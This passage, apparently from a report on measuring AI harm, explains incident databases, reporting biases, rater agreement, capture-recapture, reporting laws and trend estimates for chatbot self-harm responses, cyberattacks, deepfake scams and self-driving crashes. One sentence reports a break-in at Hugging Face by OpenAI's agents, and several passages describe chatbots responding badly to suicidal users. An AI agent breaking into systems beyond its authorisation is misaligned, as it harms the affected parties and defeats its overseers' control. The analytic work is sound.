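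One explanation is that experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also involves physical skills that are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The participants also had only four hours of training in using language models and may not have used them well. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

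People who used the models more didn't do significantly better at growing cells. But this comparison is correlational, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit.

In their study of written attack plans, described earlier, Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap between the quality of a model's own output and confirmed uplift, but they didn't test laboratory work.

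The trial also provides a rare check on expert elicitation. Before it ended, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Both figures were too high. The 95% interval for the model group's actual rate is about 2% to 13%, which excludes 27%. The predicted ratio between the groups, 2.25, lies within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So the experts were wrong about how often people with models would succeed, but the trial was too small to show whether they were wrong about how much the models would help.

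The cyber estimates rely on similar judgements, and there is no trial to check them against. An error of this size in the success rate would carry through directly to the estimate of damage. Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions before future uplift studies, which would show whether their experts predict more accurately.

### Whether capability is a good stand-in for risk

Incident data support a different objection to inferring harm from test scores. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) analysed more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database. She identified six ways in which AI leads to harm, then checked the categories against a random set of 200 incidents. The three intentional ones are systems designed to harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other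 three are errors by the AI, failures of human oversight, and harm from using a system in the wrong setting even when it works as intended.

Hoffmann concludes that so far "risk of harm correlates only weakly with model capabilities", because many incidents involve single-purpose systems. For example, apps that create fake nude images of real people appear in dozens of incidents, and their users don't need a model that can reason about chemistry or write software. CSET's *Key Takeaways From “The Mechanisms of AI Harm”* argues that policies using advanced capabilities as a proxy for risk are therefore inadequate.

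Harm depends partly on how many people have access to a system, how many want to misuse it, and whether the victims have any defence, so a weak system can do more harm than a powerful one. But a collection of incidents is poor evidence for the size of the correlation. Specialised systems may appear often because they are older and more widely used, so their risk per use could be lower. Hoffmann also warns that the database depends on journalism and over-represents incidents that attract attention.

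A second reply is that incidents from the years when no model could carry out a long cyberattack don't show how much harm will follow once one can. Murray and colleagues give a similar reason for using benchmarks instead of incident reports, which they consider too scarce and not necessarily informative about new models. CSET accepts that the pattern may change as general-purpose models spread.

Both sides can be right about different harms. The ability to make fake nude images has been easy to obtain for years, so an analyst can learn little about how many victims there will be from a higher score on a general benchmark. But when no existing tool can carry out an attack, the risk stays close to zero until some model can. Capability scores are most useful as a warning of this second kind of harm, though they don't give its probability.

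The argument from new abilities also gets weaker with time. Once criminals have had access to a capable AI model for a year or two, a lack of related incidents starts to count against a prediction of large harm, provided someone would have noticed them. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks that steal and lock a victim's data once AI can complete all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to see in their data. It would be harder to tell whether AI caused the rise, because AI models and criminals' methods would both have changed in the meantime.

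## Collecting incident records

The estimates of attackers, attempts and losses in the last section all depend on records of past harm. Most public records of AI harm begin as news stories, which databases collect and sort. Two analysts counting the same kind of harm for the same year can get totals that differ more than twentyfold, depending on which database they search and how they clean the results.

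### What each source counts

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, inspired partly by the accident records that helped make commercial flying safer. People submit articles about an event, and editors decide whether to add it. The database defines an incident broadly, as an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred, so an entry may record an unproven accusation.

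The database groups all reports about one event under a single incident number. The number of reports largely reflects press interest. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, for example, are recorded together as incident 3, which had 18 reports in 2020. By March 2025 the database held 4,743 reports of 962 incidents.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a more automated system called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. In an incident, an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these. The OECD gives two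 different figures for the average number of incidents and hazards identified, about 10 a day and about 30 a day, or roughly 3,700 and 11,000 a year.

AIAAIC is a repository of "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Like the AI Incident Database, it takes public submissions, mostly of news and trade articles, and has editors review them. It covers controversies as well as incidents, and includes systems that some people wouldn't call AI.

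The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds labels to the AI Incident Database's reports but no new incidents. A language model rates how severe each incident is for 13 types of harm, as MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes. The tracker can't confirm a pattern in the AI Incident Database because both use the same reports. It also rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

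Developers don't share a common definition of an incident, but their disclosures can contain details that journalists rarely get. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that finding out why an agent caused harm may require its activity logs, its written reasoning and information about its tools. Public databases usually lack this material because it is sensitive. Companies seldom volunteer even a basic account. The AI Incident Database began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found such responses for only 5.8% of new incidents.

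| Source | What it counts | How entries get in |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms | People submit reports and editors review them |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards, labelled separately | Language models sort the news |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies | People submit reports and editors review them |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database's incidents | A language model labels existing reports |
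| Developers' disclosures | Whatever the company chooses or the law requires | The company writes them |

No consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Databases use different definitions, which affects their totals. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. The monitor is about six times as large if hazards are excluded and about ten times as large if they are included. Neither ratio is an exact comparison, because the AI Incident Database counts near harms as incidents.

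### Six filters between a harm and a database

Most harms never reach any of these sources. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters an event must pass. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system, and make a lasting record of it. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, a database has to capture the report, and the report has to fall within the database's scope.

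The table applies the filters to two harms. In the first, a person dies after a chatbot encourages suicide. In the second, a biased screening tool rejects a qualified job applicant. All the pass rates are invented. Each is the share of cases that pass a filter, out of those that passed all the filters above it.

| Filter | Fatal chatbot case | Quiet hiring bias |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 5% |
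| Attribution | 50% | 30% |
| Recording | 80% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 75% | 10% |
| Capture | 90% | 50% |
| Scope | 100% | 80% |
| **All six** | **27%** | **0.03%** |

People notice a death, and relatives may find the chatbot conversation on a phone and speak to a journalist. A rejected applicant usually gets a short email and can't compare it with other applicants' emails. With these rates, a death linked to a chatbot is 900 times as likely to enter the database as a biased rejection. If there were 100 such deaths and 100,000 such rejections, the database would hold about 27 of the deaths and 30 of the rejections, so the two problems would look about equally common.

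The product of the six rates is the reporting propensity, and it can change even when the amount of harm stays the same. Suppose the first lawsuits lead every bereaved family to check for chatbot conversations. Attribution then rises from 50% to 100%, and the database records 54 of the same 100 deaths. A failure at the capture stage lowers the count instead. The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022, and *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the drop to a limitation in data collection rather than a real decline in incidents.

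Mengesha and colleagues expect incident databases to over-represent sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers with the means to complain. They expect the databases to miss cases such as a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language, and that the lender replaces before anyone identifies the pattern.

### From search results to a set of cases

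An analyst should write a case definition before searching, because they may be tempted to stretch it once they find interesting cases. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a template with four parts: the subjects at risk, the opportunity for harm, the countable risk event and the timeframe. For example, they consider conversations in which US users seek support for thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and ask in how many per year an AI system encourages those acts or fails to discourage them. The definition should also say whether allegations, near misses and laboratory tests count.

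The next step is to search several databases and read the results. For 2025, a language model found 12 matches for this question in the AI Incident Database. Six were cases involving individual people, three were safety tests, and three were composite stories, which describe a pattern rather than a single event. The researchers found 77 matches in the OECD monitor.

| What the analyst counts for 2025 | Total |
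|---|---|
| OECD monitor, every match | 77 |
| OECD monitor, without duplicates and composite stories | 3 |
| AI Incident Database, every match | 12 |
| AI Incident Database, individual people only | 6 |

The larger database therefore had fewer usable cases. One reason is that the OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit or a long feature that appears months later is likely to become a new entry.

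Composite stories can distort a total more than duplicates do. When the researchers estimated how many instances of harm each entry in the AI Incident Database described, they got 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two composite stories accounted for nearly all of the increase. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Such a statement can be useful evidence of how common a problem is, but it doesn't belong in a count of incidents.

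Removing duplicates requires a rule about where one incident ends and another begins. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor into a set of 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. They counted each harmful event or continuous episode as one incident, along with any lawsuits, fines or recalls that followed. They first joined records that shared an article or a database number. They then grouped records with similar summaries and dates within 45 days, and used a language model to identify which ones described the same incident. About two-thirds of the final set (6,129 incidents) came only from the OECD monitor.

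The model was instructed to keep records separate when it was unsure whether they described the same incident, because leaving a duplicate is better than erasing an incident by mistake. This is sensible for an archive, but it raises the total. An analyst who wants to argue that a harm is common should merge the doubtful records or report the total with and without merging them.

### Checking that raters agree

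Once the cases are settled, someone has to label them by type of harm, severity or apparent cause. Two raters should do this separately, at least for a random sample, and the analyst should report how often they agree. Simple percentages can flatter them when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

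Suppose two raters agree on 85% of incidents, and each labels 80% "accidental" and 20% "deliberate". If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.53, which researchers usually call moderate agreement.

Language models now do much of this labelling. Allmendinger and colleagues checked theirs against a human's labels on 100 incidents and report a kappa of 0.92. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a smaller test with less clear results. Two experts separately labelled 10 incidents under five schemes, then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each rating. The researchers compared eight language models' labels with the agreed ones. For two of the schemes they used a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

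The experts' agreement was only fair on the severity of harm (0.31) and moderate on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act (0.56). Several models matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on three of the five schemes, but four of the eight models did worse than chance on the AI Act levels. After the researchers rewrote the instructions for that scheme, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five.

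Ten incidents can't establish much because, as the MIT researchers point out, changing the label of one moves a simple agreement score by 10 percentage points. If a model matched the consensus on 8 of 10 incidents, the Wilson method used earlier for AISI's tests would give an interval from 49% to 94%. The researchers also improved the instructions using the same 10 incidents they used for the final score, so that score probably overstates how well the model will do on new ones. They plan a larger study, with some incidents held back for checking.

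The comparison also favored the models, because the experts were scored on agreement with each other and the models on agreement with the consensus. Suppose two experts agree on 7 of 10 incidents, and the consensus matches one of them on each of the other three. On average, each expert then matches the consensus on 8.5 incidents. A model that matches it on 8 beats the baseline of 7 but does worse than the average expert. And where the experts' own agreement is only 0.31, a model can match that score with only weak agreement with the consensus.

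High agreement between raters doesn't mean the labels are accurate. If a news report wrongly blames an AI system for an accident, two careful raters who read it will probably agree on the wrong cause.

### Estimating how many incidents every list missed

Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the number of unrecorded cases from the overlap between two lists, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose one list has 12 incidents, another has 8, and 3 appear on both. (These lists are invented.) The first list caught 3 of the 8 incidents on the second. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first caught about 3/8 of the total, N:

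12 / N = 3 / 8, so N = 12 × 8 / 3 = 32

The two lists contain 17 different incidents between them (12 + 8 − 3), so the estimate implies that both missed another 15.

With so little overlap, small matching mistakes can change the estimate a lot. If the analyst missed one pair of records describing the same event, the overlap would be 2 and the estimate 48. If the analyst wrongly matched one extra pair, the estimate would be 24.

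The method also assumes that the lists are independent, so an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. AI incident databases break this assumption. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources, so a widely reported incident tends to enter both and an unreported one enters neither. This makes the overlap larger than it would be if the lists were independent, which leads the method to underestimate the total number of incidents.

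For example, suppose there really are 32 incidents, and 16 of them make the national news. The first list catches 11 of these and 1 of the other 16. The second catches 7 and 1. The lists still have 12 and 8 incidents, but the expected overlap rises from 3 to about 4.9:

16 × (11/16) × (7/16) + 16 × (1/16) × (1/16) ≈ 4.9

The formula now gives about 20 incidents instead of 32. Adding a third database that draws on the same newspapers wouldn't solve the problem. A better second list would draw on other sources, such as insurance claims, hospital records or confidential reports to a regulator. Lists can also overlap too little, for instance if they cover different languages, which makes the estimate too high. News-based databases are more likely to overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low, so an analyst should usually treat the result as a minimum. The estimate also leaves out harms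 that have no chance of appearing on either list, which may include much hiring bias.

### What reporting laws add

Laws that require companies to report incidents could provide records that don't depend on journalists. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had such laws for AI, and that all of them were narrow.

| Law | Who reports | What they report |
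|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |

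*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the US think tank CSIS, gives the RAISE Act's deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours. A short deadline helps investigators reach the evidence before it disappears.

These laws help regulators more than outside analysts. None requires the authorities to publish the reports, and EU reports go to different bodies that have no duty to combine them. Mengesha and colleagues also object that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

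The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents exposed other gaps. A policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, notes that California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

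Several of GovAI's recommendations would address specific reasons that incidents go missing from records. GovAI recommends widening the scope to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends more reliable ways to trace an action to an agent, and rules on which data developers must keep. A trial of safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly, would encourage disclosure. GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and checks that developers have fixed the failures.

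The case for including near misses is strong, because they are usually more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses. But including them would make the total number of reports a worse measure of how much harm occurred, so regulators would have to count near misses separately from harms. The changes would also do little for the job applicant in the earlier example, because the state laws cover only a few developers, and the company that makes a recruitment tool is unlikely to be one of them.

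### What companies tell investors

US securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to tell investors about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these filings reflect the harms in incident databases. They sorted the incidents into 24 types of risk, then did the same with passages from 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, they could check whether a company involved had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

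In half of these cases (950), the companies did not disclose the type of risk before or after the incident. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power. For example, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already mentioned "harmful content" as a risk in its filings when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings mentioned no risk of that type.

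Half of the incidents counted as disclosed, but even one vague sentence about a type of risk was enough for a match. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. When the researchers sorted risks into seven broad categories instead of 24, the undisclosed share of harms to society fell from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counted as disclosure of damage to public information. The undisclosed share of all incidents fell less, from 50% to 42%.

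The 1,901 matched incidents are also unrepresentative of the full set of 9,001. Deliberate misuse makes up 43% of the full set but only 8% of the matched incidents, partly because many records of scams and deepfakes don't name the company that provided or deployed the AI system. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

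A company that didn't disclose a risk hasn't necessarily broken the law, since the harm may have been too small to matter to investors. A new disclosure isn't a sign of a new incident either. The researchers found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of risk, and only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type involving the same company. About 94% of the 972 came in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT had made AI risks a common topic. Filings can therefore show which risks companies think investors care about, but they are a poor way to count incidents, and a missing disclosure is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

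## Turning incident counts into rates and trends

A count of incidents can rise because people use AI more, because each use does more harm, or because databases record more of the harm. An identity separates these factors:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting propensity

Exposure is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, such as conversations or miles driven. Reporting propensity is the share of harms that pass all six filters described in the last section. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, one in 100,000 ends in harm, and a database records 2% of those cases. The database will add 20 incidents that year. If it adds 40 the next year, exposure, the rate of harm or reporting propensity may have doubled, or more than one of them may have changed.

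The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This 55% increase is close to the 50% a year that Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, gives for 2022 to 2024. If the incidents are independent of one another, the 95% interval for the growth is 32% to 83%, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. But the increase is consistent with every row of the table below, because the three changes in each row multiply to about 1.55.

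| Possible explanation | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Reporting propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People used AI more | × 1.55 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Each use did more harm | × 1 | × 1.55 | × 1 |
| The database caught more cases | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.55 |
| Use tripled while each use became safer | × 3 | × 0.52 | × 1 |
| Use doubled and did more harm, but reporting halved | × 2 | × 1.55 | × 0.5 |

The share of incidents that get reported can fall simply because journalists lose interest in a subject. According to an analysis published by the AI Incident Database, reports about robots declined sharply after 2018 because journalists shifted their focus, while reports about self-driving cars kept growing.

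The count for the latest year is also likely to grow, because editors keep adding incidents to past years and the most recent year is usually the least complete. An analyst should compare counts taken the same length of time after each year ended. Mengesha and colleagues built a three-month delay into their counting software to allow for late reports.

A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey provides a check that doesn't depend on journalists. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent at affected organisations, although an organisation can report only the failures it has noticed.

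### Dividing by the amount of AI news

The monthly count of incidents in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. The OECD also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, a share it calculates by dividing the number of incidents and hazards by the number of AI-related events in its news feed.

The share corrects for growth in press coverage of AI and in the number of articles the monitor collects. If editors double their coverage of everything to do with AI, recorded incidents and total AI events both double, and the share stays the same.

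Incidents as a share of AI news events don't correct for exposure, because the denominator counts news events rather than uses of AI. Suppose a monitor finds 300 incidents among 10,000 AI events one year and 600 among 24,000 the next. The share falls from 3% to 2.5%, perhaps because of a wave of product launches and investment deals. That same fall is consistent with recorded incidents per use rising by a third, if people used AI 50% more in the second year, or falling by a third, if use tripled.

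The share also doesn't correct for changes in how much editors care about harm compared with other AI stories. If they tire of reporting deepfakes but still cover every new model, the share falls even if the number of victims stays the same.

The monitor's total of about 19,500 includes both incidents and hazards. Recent hazards include a forecast that advanced AI could cause a collapse in asset prices and a plan to put a data centre in orbit, so an analyst who wants to count harm should filter out the hazards.

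Shares can mislead in the same way when an analyst compares types of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that some have a growing share of coverage, some have a declining share, and others come and go. A theme's count may still grow while its share declines. If privacy incidents rise from 100 to 120 while all incidents rise from 500 to 800, the privacy share falls from 20% to 15%.

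### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure from available public sources instead of relying on the incident count. The analyst writes a question in the four-part form described earlier, then estimates harm and exposure for two periods and compares how fast each grew.

The researchers rank the estimates in four tiers according to the evidence behind them.

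| Tier | What the analyst does | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the figure from an authoritative source | Complete records exist, such as crash filings |
| 2 | Combines partial sources into an estimate | Several sources each cover part of the question |
| 3 | Asks experts for a plausible range | No public figures support even a rough estimate |
| 4 | Abstains | The range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree |

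A rate is only as certain as the less certain of the two estimates used to calculate it. Incident databases usually give a lower bound on harm, since the true number of cases can't be smaller than the number of genuine cases on record. Declining to estimate a rate when data are missing keeps an analyst from treating the gap as evidence that nothing happened, and it shows regulators which data to collect.

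Incident counts can show how fast cases are growing even when they miss most of them. If a source captures 1% of cases in both years, its count grows at the same rate as the real number of cases. But if the share it captures changes, the trend is distorted. If it captures 2% in the second year, its count doubles even when the real number of cases stays the same.

The two trends place the question in one of four categories, or in a fifth called "Unclassifiable" if either direction is too uncertain.

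| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Continued monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protection for the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Possibly nothing new |

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a harm labeled "Mitigating" can still be growing in total, because exposure may rise faster than the rate falls. The label is also slightly misleading. It implies that safeguards reduced the harm, but two trends can't establish why a rate fell.

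### Chatbots and self-harm

Their paper's main example is the question from the last section about US users who turn to chatbots with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. They count bad chatbot responses as the harm. This category is much broader than the deaths reported in the news, and a change in the number of bad responses doesn't establish a change in the number of people who hurt themselves.

Mengesha and colleagues began with the number of weekly ChatGPT users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed that 18% of these users were in the US, and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the figure up to cover other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.

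OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That rate gives about 51,000 people a week among 34 million users and about 365,000 among 243 million. The researchers counted one conversation for each of these users and added up the months, which gave about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

The researchers then estimated the share of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly, using OpenAI's tests of several models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They estimated that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired responses 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December.

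| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Undesired responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

Exposure rose and the rate fell, so the case counts as "Mitigating", even though the second year had 1.6 million more undesired responses.

Annual totals don't show how the number of undesired responses changed within 2025. Under the researchers' assumptions, chatbots gave about 130,000 undesired responses in both January 2024 and December 2025, although they had seven times as many users by the later date. The yearly total rose because use grew quickly in the first half of 2025, before the better models arrived. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

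The news databases are little help in checking the estimate. The AI Incident Database has six cases involving individual people for 2025 and two for 2024. If the true number had been the same in both years, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 29% of the time. Their software also does not report a trend when either year has fewer than three matches, so it would not report one here.

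### How certain the category is

The researchers judged that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They treat these ranges as 95% intervals on a logarithmic scale, where a change in a rate becomes a subtraction:

change in harm per exposure = ln(4/2.4) − ln(12/4) = 0.51 − 1.10 = −0.59

On this scale, a harm estimate has a standard deviation of ln(2)/1.96, or 0.35, and an exposure estimate has one of ln(1.5)/1.96, or 0.21. The change involves two of each, so its standard deviation is:

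√(2 × 0.35² + 2 × 0.21²) = 0.58

The estimated fall is therefore only about one standard deviation from no change. The probability that the rate fell is about 82%, and the probability that it rose is about 14%. The remaining 4% or so is the probability that it moved by less than about 5%, which the researchers count as flat.

To make the result more cautious, they then assign only the difference between the two probabilities (82% − 14%, or about 68%) to the named categories, in proportion to how likely each one is, and call the rest unclassifiable. Their published result is 58.6% Mitigating, 9.8% Escalating and 31.6% Unclassifiable.

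The decimals make these figures look more precise than they are, because the uncertainty factors are rough judgements. The figure for Mitigating would be about 79% if the harm estimates were accurate to within a factor of 1.5, and about 39% if they could be wrong by a factor of three.

The calculation also assumes that errors in the harm and exposure estimates are unrelated, but the researchers calculated harm from exposure. If they overestimated the number of conversations by half, they also overestimated the undesired responses by half, and the rate is unaffected. For the same reason, the 0.15% figure cancels out of the rate. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results and on how many people were using chatbots when each model was in service.

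### What the fall assumes

OpenAI designed and ran the tests behind this estimate, and it has an interest in showing that its newer models are safer. It published some results only as relative changes or on a chart, so the researchers had to work out the absolute percentages. It gave no results for models older than GPT-4o, so they assumed the 60% for early 2024.

The tests also used conversations that OpenAI described as challenging. Suppose, using invented figures, that only 10% of real conversations are that difficult and that chatbots respond badly to 5% of the others in both years. The overall rate would then fall from 10.5% to about 7.8%, a drop of a quarter instead of nearly half. The number of undesired responses would more than double, from about 420,000 to 940,000. The category would still be "Mitigating", but an official who saw only the original figures would greatly overestimate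 the number of undesired responses and underestimate how fast they were growing.

The researchers also applied OpenAI's results to every other chatbot, including those of companies that had published nothing comparable. The effect of this assumption is easy to check with a calculation that isn't in their paper. Suppose ChatGPT had 65% of use in 2025 and improved as estimated, while the other 35% stayed at the 2024 rate of 0.60:

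0.65 × 0.33 + 0.35 × 0.60 ≈ 0.43

There would then have been about 5.1 million undesired responses in 2025 instead of 4 million. That is more than twice the 2024 total, but the rate would still have fallen. Even if the other chatbots had responded badly every time in 2025, the overall rate would have been about 0.57, slightly below 0.60. So the direction of the trend doesn't depend much on the other companies, provided that OpenAI's results are sound and that all chatbots started at about the same rate.

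An average can also hide a group whose risk is rising. Most of the best-known deaths involve teenagers, who are drawn to character-based chatbots that agree with them. Character.AI, the largest of these services, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Several of the deaths followed thousands of messages, and models can behave worse as a conversation gets longer. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for character-based chatbot services.

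The evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that ChatGPT's newer models did better than its older ones on OpenAI's difficult test conversations. It gives some reason to think that undesired responses per conversation fell across the US, but it is much weaker evidence of how many such responses there were.

### When the trend has no denominator

Mengesha and colleagues were unable to classify two types of deliberate harm, largely because failed attempts so rarely become public.

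For AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies, the researchers used annual reports on data breaches from Verizon, a telecommunications company. Recorded breaches at financial companies with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 one year to 50 the next. Across the whole financial sector, recorded breaches rose from 927 to 1,300.

The fall at large companies may not be real. Verizon didn't know the company's size for 648 of the sector's breaches in the first year and 892 in the second. If more than about 27% of those were at large companies, breaches at large companies rose. The set of organisations giving Verizon data also changes from year to year.

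Exposure is even harder to estimate. Among large financial companies, 96% of the recorded incidents in the second year were successful breaches. Attackers surely don't succeed that often. Companies probably deal with failed attacks themselves and call in outside investigators mainly after a breach, so the data include almost no failed attacks and can't be used to estimate the total number of attempts. No source recorded which breaches involved AI, so the researchers had to assume that nearly all sophisticated attacks now do.

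The harm data are better for investment scams that use deepfakes. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. But it did not report how many of them mentioned AI until 2025, when about 4,400 did, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Many victims also never complain. Older surveys suggest that only about 5% of people who lose money to mass-market fraud report it to the government or a consumer organisation.

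The result depends on the choice of denominator. About 249 million US adults use the internet, and that number has barely changed, so complaints of investment fraud per internet user rose by about half. If the number of scam attempts quadrupled, complaints per attempt fell by about 60%. Security companies' figures for the growth of deepfakes range from 300% to 1,300%, but cover different periods and kinds of attack.

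Mengesha and colleagues think attempts probably grew faster than losses, which would mean people are getting better at recognising these scams. They are still right not to classify the trend, because a regulator who saw it labelled "Mitigating" might relax protections based on little more than a guess.

### Incidents per unit of use

Insurers need a rate that combines many kinds of harm, since a single policy may cover them all. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) plot the ratio of an incident index to a usage index for the most advanced AI models. They also test how much the result changes when they leave out one or two components.

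A ratio of this kind is more informative than a count, but an analyst can easily make it fall without any improvement in safety. Trout and colleagues report that businesses' spending on advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025, more than quadrupling. As a crude illustration, separate from their index, dividing the 55% growth in the AI Incident Database by this growth in spending would show incidents per dollar falling by more than 60%.

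One problem is that the two numbers cover different things. The database includes crashes, deepfakes made with free apps, and harm to people who use chatbots at home, none of which has much to do with business spending. Spending also isn't the same as use. If prices halve, a company can use twice as much AI for the same money. If companies switch to more expensive models, spending rises faster than use.

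Timing can bias the ratio too. A lawsuit over a death may make a conversation public a year after it took place. If use triples each year and every incident takes a year to surface, dividing this year's reports by this year's use gives a third of the true rate. If the growth rate stays constant, the error is the same every year and doesn't affect the trend. But if the growth rate rises, the ratio falls even if AI is no safer.

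Dividing incidents by use also gives every incident the same weight. Trout and colleagues argue that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. The number of incidents per use could therefore fall while the expected loss per use rises. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one of those models could harm thousands of businesses on the same day, and a database might record it as a single incident.

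Leaving out one component at a time shows whether the result depends on a single unusual source, but not whether all the sources share a bias. If every incident series relies on the press, a change in journalists' interest will affect all of them, and the ratio will look stable whichever one the analyst removes.

### Crashes per mile

Self-driving cars offer much better data, because US law requires companies to report certain crashes and the distance driven is a natural measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reports of crashes involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of reported crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 per million miles to 5.4. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability of "Mitigating" at 91%.

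Chance has little effect on crash counts this large, with 95% margins of roughly 8% for 2024 and 6% for 2025. The counts may still be somewhat too high, since two companies can report the same crash.

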